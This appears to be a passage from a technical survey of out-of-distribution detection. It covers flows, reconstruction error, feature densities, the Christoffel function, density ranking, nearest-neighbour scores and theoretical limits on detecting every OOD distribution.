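A check on reconstruction error flags (2, 0). But density and reconstruction error have no common unit. If the coordinates are in centimetres, the density on a curve is in probability per centimetre and the error is in centimetres. Switching to millimetres multiplies every error by ten but shifts every log-density by the same constant, so a plain sum of the two could rank inputs differently after the switch.

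Assuming Gaussian noise of width τ around the set puts them on one scale:

score = log p(projection) − error²/(2τ²)

Apart from a constant, this is roughly the logarithm of the blurred density. The ranking depends on τ. At τ = 0.5, (2, 0) and (−1, 0) tie, because each scores 2 below (1, 0). At τ = 1, (2, 0) scores only 0.5 below (1, 0), so it ranks as more normal than (−1, 0). At τ = 0.1, it scores 50 below (1, 0) and ranks as less normal than (−1, 0). Alternatively, each number can have its own threshold, but the allowed false alarms must then be divided between them.

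Checking the reconstruction error can also fail. Caterini and colleagues found that rectangular flows reconstructed Fashion-MNIST with smaller errors than MNIST, whichever dataset they were trained on. The error would therefore help a model trained on clothing to detect digits, but a model trained on digits would accept clothing. The researchers suspect that the architecture is biased, since the result was the same with separate training.

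### Turning an unusual code into a distance

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) combine the two kinds of evidence inside an ordinary Glow flow, which keeps all D dimensions. A flow would reconstruct every input perfectly in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors grow where its inverse is steep. They argue that the inverse is steep just off the support, where the density changes abruptly.

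They add a second source of error on purpose. Typical noise vectors have a length close to √D, or 55.4 for CIFAR-10. If the noise vector z of an input has a different length, the method moves it towards the typical length by

λ · ((‖z‖ − √D)/√D)²

and then decodes it. The score is the distance between the original image and the decoded one. With λ = 50, the value used for CIFAR-10, a vector of length 56 moves by about 0.005 and one of length 63.9 by about 1.16. The decoder turns this shift into a distance in pixel space, where it adds to the rounding error. Here λ takes over the role of τ, and Osada and colleagues chose it by experiment.

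The table gives the AUROC for the typicality of the noise vector, the reconstruction error without the deliberate shift, and the combined score. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 photographs, and the adversarial images are photographs with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier.

| Training data and OOD data | Typicality | Reconstruction error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.849 | 0.925 | 0.936 |
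| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 0.842 | 0.942 | 0.957 |
| TinyImageNet and CelebA | 0.975 | 0.467 | 0.956 |
| TinyImageNet and bedrooms | 0.988 | 0.620 | 0.990 |
| TinyImageNet and adversarial images | 0.519 | 0.924 | 0.924 |

The combination does about as well as the better of its two parts, even when the other is close to chance, which supports using both. However, the experiments do not include SVHN, so they don't show whether the method corrects the best-known inversion. The reconstruction error also depends on numerical precision, so the same flow could give different scores on hardware with smaller rounding errors.

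### Results for two-step models and rectangular flows

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of normal images accepted and the share of OOD images flagged. They set each threshold using training images from both datasets, though a developer would not have the OOD images. The two-step models in the table score images by log p_Z alone. Their codes come from a Wasserstein autoencoder, whose training also pushes the codes towards a chosen distribution such as a Gaussian.

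| Density model | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, one step | Two steps | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 36.4% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 46.1% |
| Autoregressive | 9.9% | 69.8% | 15.5% | 40.1% |
| Variational autoencoder | 96.1% | 92.5% | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| Energy-based | 32.5% | 57.2% | 46.4% | 49.3% |

Accepting every image would give 50% accuracy. The one-step flow's accuracy is 18.6%, so it separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN quite well but in the wrong order, and reversing its decisions would give 81.4%. The two-step model makes fewer wrong decisions than the flow, but it hardly distinguishes the two datasets at this threshold, since reversing its decisions would give only 53.9%.

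With models trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested against MNIST, the flow and the autoregressive model improved greatly, but the variational autoencoder was already at 96.1% and got slightly worse. Its likelihood includes a penalty for poor reconstruction, which p_Z lacks. If it reconstructs clothing better than digits whichever dataset it is trained on, as Caterini and colleagues' flows do, its good one-step result may have little to do with what it learned about clothing. Swapping the two datasets would test this, but Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report only one direction.

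They left out the volume term because real encoders and decoders are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Including it lowered the two-step flow's results from 95.4% to 85.7% and from 46.1% to 40.2%. It did not improve the CIFAR-10 result of any two-step model they tested. This is a problem for the theory, which concerns the density with the volume term. Without that term, the ranking depends on the coordinates the encoder happened to learn, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection to pixel densities also applies to densities of the codes.

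Rectangular flows passed the swap test on the grayscale pair, with the volume term included in the score. With separate training, accuracy was 98% with digits as the normal data and 96% with clothing, so the ranking depended on the training data. With joint training, accuracy was 77% to 97% for digits and 78% to 91% for clothing, depending on how the method computed the volume term. Joint training's better fit on the circle therefore did not lead to better detection. Neither kind of training worked well on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

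### Density in pretrained features

A pretrained classifier can replace the encoder, but without a decoder there is no reconstruction error. A density estimated on the classifier's features also cannot recover information that those features lack.

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, fit a Glow flow to the features just before a classifier's last layer. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the flow's AUROC was 0.961 against SVHN and 0.859 against CIFAR-100. The classifier's top probability scored 0.886 and 0.859, so the density helped only against SVHN's house numbers. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the flow scored 0.982 on Textures, where the best competing method scored 0.904, but 0.818 on iNaturalist, where even the top probability scored 0.884. Like the detectors based on low-variance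 directions, the flow detected a different kind of image better than new classes of ordinary photographs.

These results depend on scaling each feature vector to length 1, which raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.577 to 0.859. The paper's explanation is that the length mostly reflects the classifier's confidence, not the image's content. Scaling also puts all the features on a sphere, which makes their distribution degenerate. A flow can then raise its likelihood without limit by concentrating density near the sphere, where scaled OOD features also lie.

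This may partly explain why longer training made detection worse. In one test, the AUROC fell from 0.961 after the first epoch, or pass through the data, to 0.844 after the thousandth, while the likelihoods of normal and OOD features both rose. The decline began long before the likelihood on held-out normal data got worse, so a developer without OOD data can't tell when to stop. The paper uses one epoch of training throughout.

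*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) uses a diffusion model instead of a flow. It compares this model with simpler scores on the same ResNet-18 features, so only the density varies. The table gives the AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD data. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
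|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.629 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.658 |
| Gaussian with independent coordinates | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Diffusion, noise density only | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model beats the simpler densities by a wide margin. On ImageNet-200, its likelihood performs close to chance on near-OOD data and worse than a single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. They conclude that, apart from this case, better density estimators are better at detecting OOD data. The Gaussian mixture fits that conclusion poorly, since it is more flexible than a single Gaussian but does worse in all four columns. The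 distance to the nearest training features, which needs no trained density model, does best in every column.

The volume term again helped little. Leaving it out and scoring only the density of the noise vector improved results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 and made them slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Longer training helped here, whereas it hurt in the flow experiments. The diffusion likelihood did not separate normal from OOD features after 59 epochs, but it did after 1,999. Stopping training early is therefore not a good rule for all feature densities.

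### Features or density?

In Choi and colleagues' test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a Glow had an AUROC of 0.075 on pixels and 0.961 on classifier features. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment on the same pair, a single Gaussian on the features of another network already reached 0.939. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from replacing pixels with features, and the more flexible density can add little. The comparison is not entirely fair to the pixel model, because the classifier also learned from class labels.

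Comparisons between flows give similar results. On the same CIFAR-10 features, RealNVP, Glow and a residual flow scored 0.921, 0.970 and 0.969 against SVHN, but 0.863, 0.859 and 0.803 against CIFAR-100. Cook and colleagues say residual flows are the better density estimators, yet the residual flow was clearly the worst against CIFAR-100, the harder of the two datasets to detect.

They also fitted a flow to the features of each of 80 ImageNet classifiers and tested it on Textures. The AUROC was higher for networks whose features formed tight clusters within each class (a correlation of 0.72) and lower for networks whose features spread widely over the sphere (−0.68). The tightness of the clusters had almost no correlation with classification accuracy, so a developer can't use accuracy to choose a good network for this purpose. But the correlations with AUROC come from a single OOD dataset,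 which differs strongly from ordinary photographs.

Forte, a detector from 2024, takes features from several networks trained without class labels and describes each image by a few nearest-neighbour statistics, such as whether it falls within the neighbourhood of a reference image. It then fits a simple density model to these statistics, which avoids fitting a density in hundreds of dimensions. Because Forte changes both the features and the density model, comparing it with a pixel model cannot show which change is responsible for any improvement.

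## Which detectors still work when the distribution has no density?

Some scores are defined even when the data have no density. They include the Christoffel function, which uses averages of polynomials; density ranking, which uses only the order of the densities; and the distance to the nearest training points. All of them can flag inputs outside the data's support, but each relies on its own assumption, and no score can detect every OOD distribution.

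### The Christoffel function

To score an input x, the Christoffel function considers every polynomial P of degree at most n that equals 1 at x. Its value is the smallest average of P² that any of them has over the training data:

Λₙ(x) = minimum of the average of P(z)² over the data z, subject to P(x) = 1

The empirical Christoffel function at a point x is the smallest mean square, over the data, of any polynomial up to a chosen degree that equals 1 at x. If x lies far from the data, some polynomial can equal 1 at x and stay close to 0 on the data, so the function is small there. If x lies among the data, a polynomial that equals 1 at x is usually also large at neighbouring points. A detector therefore flags points where the function is low. *The empirical Christoffel function with applications in Machine Learning* (Lasserre and Pauwels, 2017) brought the function from approximation theory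 to outlier detection and shows that shifting, rotating or rescaling the coordinates does not change it.

At degree 1, the function is the Mahalanobis distance in another form. Any polynomial of degree 1 can be written as P(z) = c + b·(z − μ), where μ is the mean of the data. If Σ is their covariance, the average of P² is c² + bᵀΣb, and the condition at x is c + b·(x − μ) = 1. Minimising the average under this condition gives

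1/Λ₁(x) = 1 + M²(x)

where M² is the squared Mahalanobis distance. An input at a squared distance of 9 gets the value 0.1. If x deviates in a zero-variance direction, some polynomial equals 1 at x and 0 on all the data, so the value is exactly 0. This corresponds to an infinite distance, as with the variance norm.

Polynomials of higher degree extend this to curved sets. If the data lie on the unit circle, the polynomial (x² + y² − 1)/3 is 0 at every data point and 1 at (2, 0), so Λ₂ is 0 at (2, 0). Λ₂ is also 0 at the centre, because 1 − x² − y² is 0 on the circle and 1 there. The table gives the values for data spread evenly around the circle.

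| Point | Λ at degree 1 | Λ at degree 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), on the circle | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0), the centre | 1.00 | 0 |
| (2, 0), outside | 0.11 | 0 |

The Christoffel function can be used to score how normal a point is, with higher scores for more normal points. When the data are uniform on a circle, the degree-1 function gives its highest score to the centre, where there are no data. The degree-2 function is 0.2 on the circle and 0 everywhere else in the plane.

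Pauwels, Putinar and Lasserre (2018), in *Data analysis from empirical moments and the Christoffel function*, prove a general version. They consider the smallest set that contains the support and consists of all solutions of some polynomial equations. Once n reaches the highest degree among these equations, the Christoffel function is positive on this set and 0 everywhere else.

The set can be larger than the support. If the data cover only the right half of the circle, any polynomial that is 0 on them is 0 on the whole circle, so (−1, 0) gets a positive value although no data fall there. If the data cover a stretch of a sine wave, only the zero polynomial is 0 on all of it, so the function is positive throughout the plane at every degree and the detector needs a threshold again. The method therefore assumes that polynomials of fairly low degree, in the coordinates the developer uses, describe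 the support well.

The function can also recover the density within the set. Pauwels and colleagues proved that on a circle, a sphere or a torus, a rescaled version of Λₙ converges to this density as n grows, if the density is continuous and positive. They applied this to the positions of 12,176 double stars on the celestial sphere, and the region of highest density matched the Milky Way.

Pieces of different dimension remain hard to compare. An isolated point with probability p has a value of at least p, because P² equals 1 there and is never negative elsewhere. For data spread evenly around a circle, the value is 1/(2n + 1), which shrinks as the degree n rises. A high degree therefore favours lower-dimensional pieces, as a narrow blur does.

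### Finding the dimension from a matrix

To compute the function, software lists all products of the coordinates up to degree n. For two coordinates and degree 2, these are 1, x, y, x², xy and y². The moment matrix has one row and one column for each of these six items, and each entry is the average over the data of the row item times the column item. On the circle, x² + y² − 1 = 0, so one row is a linear combination of the others and the rank drops from 6 to 5.

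How fast the rank grows with the degree n shows the dimension of the set. From degree 1 to 4, the rank grows linearly for the circle (3, 5, 7, 9) and quadratically for data that fill part of the plane (3, 6, 10, 15). Pauwels and colleagues show that, for large enough n, the rank is a polynomial in n whose degree is that dimension. In their simulations with 20,000 points, a quadratic fitted the ranks well for a sphere, a torus and another curved surface, but not for a solid cube.

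If the set does not split into several algebraic pieces and the data have a density within it, the sample's matrix has the correct rank with probability one once the number of points reaches that rank. Five random points on the circle are therefore enough at degree 2, which agrees with the classical fact that five points determine a conic.

This guarantee fails for a set made of several pieces. Pauwels and colleagues give the example of a cross formed by two line segments, each with half the probability. In about one in 500 random samples of ten points, all the points fall on the same segment, and the rank is then too low.

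### What noise does

Noise with a density makes the moment matrix invertible and the function positive everywhere. If the noise is small, the function is still much smaller far from the circle than on it. For example, if Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves the points on the circle, Λ₂ is about 0.00004 at (2, 0) and about 0.2 on the circle. At (1.01, 0), one standard deviation outside the circle, it is about 0.17, so the detector would treat that point as nearly normal.

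Pauwels and colleagues prove that the function approaches its noiseless version as a perturbation of the moment matrix shrinks, but they leave a quantitative analysis of noise to later work. The rank is also no longer exact, because software has to count the singular values above some cutoff. Their simulations used a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰, which suits exact data with rounding errors but not noisy measurements.

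A pseudo-inverse would bring back the Gaussian detector's blind spot. It gives the correct value for points on the set, but leaves out the polynomials that are 0 on all the data, which are needed to detect that (2, 0) is out of distribution.

### The cost of polynomials

The moment matrix for D coordinates and degree n has (D + n)!/(D!·n!) rows. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 coordinates, even degree 2 gives 4,723,201 rows, and storing the matrix in double precision would take about 180 terabytes.

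More memory would not solve the problem. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the rank of the matrix is at most 50,000, and millions of independent polynomials are 0 on every training image. Almost every new image, normal or not, would get the value 0. The same shortage of data makes a Gaussian's covariance matrix singular, but only when there are far fewer images.

Choosing the degree is also difficult. In *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function*, Vu, Bachoc and Pauwels (2020) derive how the degree and the threshold should depend on the sample size N, but only for supports with positive volume. If the density does not approach zero near the edge of the support, the error in the estimated support shrinks at a rate close to N^(−1/(D+2)). Halving the error takes about 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as much in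 eight.

### Christoffel detectors in 2026

*Early Failure Prediction from Near-Anomaly Detection* (Billet, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2026) uses the Christoffel function Λₙ to look for circuit boards that pass every electrical test but lie close to the edge of the normal range. Its method, CANARI, relies on the fact that as the degree n increases, 1/Λₙ grows like a power of n inside the support and exponentially outside it. The score is the ratio of 1/Λ₄ to 1/Λ₁, and a high ratio suggests that a board is close to the edge.

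The tests produce between 18 and 1,139 measurements per board. Billet and colleagues consider the function very demanding or impossible to compute above eight dimensions, so they first compress the measurements with an autoencoder. With eight numbers per board, the matrix for degree 4 has only 495 rows. However, the detector misses any deviation that the encoder discards.

CANARI was tested on artificial near-anomalies, made by moving some measurements close to their permitted limits. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.55 over eight datasets, and the best fixed threshold on the ordinary score averaged 0.41. The best setting for CANARI's own threshold varied between datasets. Since nobody knows which real boards were about to fail, the experiment does not show how well the method predicts failures. The proof of slow growth inside the support assumes a density, so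 it does not cover degenerate data.

*Cost Trade-offs in Matrix Inversion Updates for Streaming Outlier Detection* (Grivet and Travé-Massuyès, 2026) compares ways of updating the inverse matrix when new data arrive. For one new data point and a matrix with 495 rows, its formulas give about 1 million operations for an update and 100 million for inverting the matrix again.

In *A Christoffel-like function for high-dimensional support inference in graphical models*, Lasserre and Slot (2026) split the calculation into smaller ones when many variables are independent, or become independent once others are known. If all variables were independent, each would need only a matrix with n + 1 rows. But Lasserre and Slot assume that the data have a density, so their guarantees do not cover distributions without one.

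### Density ranking

Density ranking replaces the density at x with the share of the probability at points whose density is no higher:

α(x) = probability that a random data point has a density no higher than that of x

For data with a density, α ranks inputs in the same order as the density, apart from ties, so using it hardly changes the AUROC. Its advantage is a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Flagging inputs with α below 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%, whatever the units of the data.

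For degenerate data, Chen ranks points by the order that kernel density estimates converge to as their bandwidth shrinks. Points on lower-dimensional pieces come first, and the density within each piece determines the order of points on pieces of equal dimension.

In one of Chen's examples, 70% of the probability is spread evenly over a square, 25% is spread evenly over a circle inside it, and 5% is on a single point of the circle. The single point gets α = 1, the rest of the circle 0.95 and the rest of the square 0.70. Points outside the square have zero density and get 0. The single point ranks highest although it has the least probability, so a developer who uses density ranking as a detector also assumes that inputs on lower-dimensional sets are more normal.

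Chen estimates α by fitting a kernel density estimate and calculating the share of training points whose estimated density is no higher than that of x. This share stays stable even when the density estimate does not. Chen tested both on the earlier mixture of a standard normal distribution and the single value 2. As the sample grew from 5,000 to 50 million points, the density estimate's peak at 2 kept rising, but the ranking of points by estimated density hardly changed.

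Chen proves that the average error of the estimated ranking goes to zero, whether the average is over the data or over volume, but the largest error does not go to zero. In the example, the true ranking is 1 at exactly 2 but only about 0.03 right beside it. The kernel estimate is too high in a narrow zone around 2, so it ranks points there near the top. With a bandwidth of 0.01, fewer than one data point in 1,000 is in the zone but not exactly 2, so the error barely affects the average over the data. An OOD distribution concentrated in the zone would still escape detection.

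The proof assumes that the data lie on smooth pieces and that the density on each piece is bounded above and away from zero. It also requires N·h^(D+4) to grow faster than log N as the bandwidth h shrinks, so the sample size N must be enormous when D is large. For images, density ranking is therefore mainly a way to define a meaningful order, and a practical detector would have to apply it to a small number of features.

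### Distance to the nearest training points

A nearest-neighbour detector scores an input by its distance to the k-th nearest training point and flags large distances. All training points lie on the support, so an input at distance v from the support scores at least v, regardless of the dimension or sample size. The score of a point on the support goes to zero as the sample grows, so with enough data the detector can recognise any fixed off-support input.

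How much data it needs depends on the intrinsic dimension. On a d-dimensional piece with density r, a small ball of radius R contains about N·r·V_d·R^d training points, where V_d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Setting this number equal to k gives the typical distance

R ≈ (k / (N·r·V_d))^(1/d)

Halving the typical distance from a point to its nearest neighbor in the data takes twice as much data on a curve and four times as much on a surface. Pope and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of 26, at which it would take about 67 million times as much.

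The formula also shows why a single threshold treats pieces of different dimension unequally. In the earlier example, 99% of the probability lies on a square with sides of length 1, and 1% lies on a segment of length 1. The table gives the typical distance to the tenth neighbour for points away from the square's edges and the segment's ends.

| Training points | Distance on the square | Distance on the segment |
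|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0005 |

If the threshold accepts 95% of normal data, a detector with 10,000 training points flags nearly the whole segment. With a million, it accepts nearly all of the segment, and the false alarms fall on the square. Sample size has the same effect here as kernel width in a kernel density estimate. The overall false-alarm rate is 5% in both cases, so a developer who checks only that rate would not notice the change.

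The method also assumes that distance in the chosen coordinates reflects how different two inputs are. Unlike the Christoffel function, it can rank inputs differently if the units of one coordinate change from metres to centimetres.

### Nearest neighbours in fewer dimensions

Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, illustrate the difficulty of finding near neighbours in high dimensions with 50,000 points spread evenly over a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube containing ten of the points needs sides of about 0.996, so the neighbourhood spans almost the full range of every coordinate. If the points instead filled a ten-dimensional cube inside the same space, sides of 0.43 would be enough. Nearest-neighbour detection can therefore be easier when the data lie on a low-dimensional set.

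Ghosal and colleagues change how a classifier learns its features. Normally, the logit of class c is the sum of w_c·h over all features, where h is a feature's value and w_c is its weight for that class. Their method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, keeps only the s largest terms of this sum. The logit for "dog" might then depend on features for tails and noses, and the logit for "laptop" on features for screens and keyboards. After training, the detector scales each feature vector to length 1 and measures its distance to the k-th nearest feature vector from the training images.

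On a network trained on CIFAR-100, the new method missed 31.3% of OOD images at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, while ordinary nearest-neighbour detection missed 47.2%. The AUROC rose from 0.853 to 0.908. The improvement was smaller with CIFAR-10 as the training data, where the new method missed 50.1% of images from similar datasets, compared with 58.3% for the ordinary one.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the difficulty of nearest-neighbour detection with many features to an error term of order (k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2), where m is the number of features. But their theorem treats the distance as an estimate of a density in m dimensions, which degenerate features do not have. Fewer features are also not always better, because dropping features can remove the difference between normal and OOD images. In their experiments, an intermediate number worked best. Their method requires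 training the classifier in a particular way, whereas ordinary nearest-neighbour detection works with any existing network. The ordinary version remains strong, and in the 2025 comparison by Järve and colleagues it beat every density they fitted to the same features.

### Why no detector can catch everything

Zhang and colleagues prove that for almost any score there are OOD distributions that it cannot detect at all, even if the score uses perfect knowledge of the training distribution. Their proof constructs such a distribution:

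1. Group the possible inputs by their score.
2. Keep the total probability of each group unchanged.
3. Within the groups, move probability from some inputs to others.

The new distribution differs from the original but has the same distribution of scores. At every threshold, the detector therefore flags the same share of OOD inputs as of normal ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. This only requires that a noticeable share of the scores each come from more than one input. An exception would be one-dimensional data where the score is the measurement itself.

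In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the training data follow a standard normal distribution in a plane. The OOD data come from the same distribution, except that the second coordinate changes sign whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs. The OOD points therefore fall in only two of the four quadrants. The sign change doesn't alter a point's distance from the centre, so it doesn't alter the point's density under the training distribution either.

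For data spread evenly around the unit circle, the Christoffel function and density ranking each give every point on the circle the same value, so neither can detect an OOD distribution confined to the right half. Nearest-neighbour distances vary slightly from point to point, but only because of chance gaps between the training points.

These OOD distributions lie on the support of the training data, so the proposition does not rule out a detector that recognises every off-support input. The Christoffel function at degree 2 is such a detector for the circle. A developer can therefore get a strong guarantee by assuming that OOD inputs never fall on the support, but the developer cannot confirm this assumption from the training data.

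Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study whether an algorithm trained only on in-distribution data can approach the best available detector for every OOD distribution under consideration as the training sample grows. They prove that this is generally impossible if OOD distributions may overlap with the training distribution. On the circle, for instance, the best detector depends on whether the OOD inputs fall on the left or the right half, and an algorithm cannot learn which from any amount of in-distribution data.

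Separate supports are not always enough either, because the algorithm must also be able to choose from a rich enough set of detectors. One positive result shows that when the set of possible inputs is finite, learning is possible if the supports are separate and the algorithm can choose practically any rule for accepting and rejecting inputs. With unlimited data, it could accept every input it has seen and reject all others. Images with 8-bit pixels form a finite set, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images in the MNIST format alone, so a real detector has to make assumptions about the normal images it has not seen.
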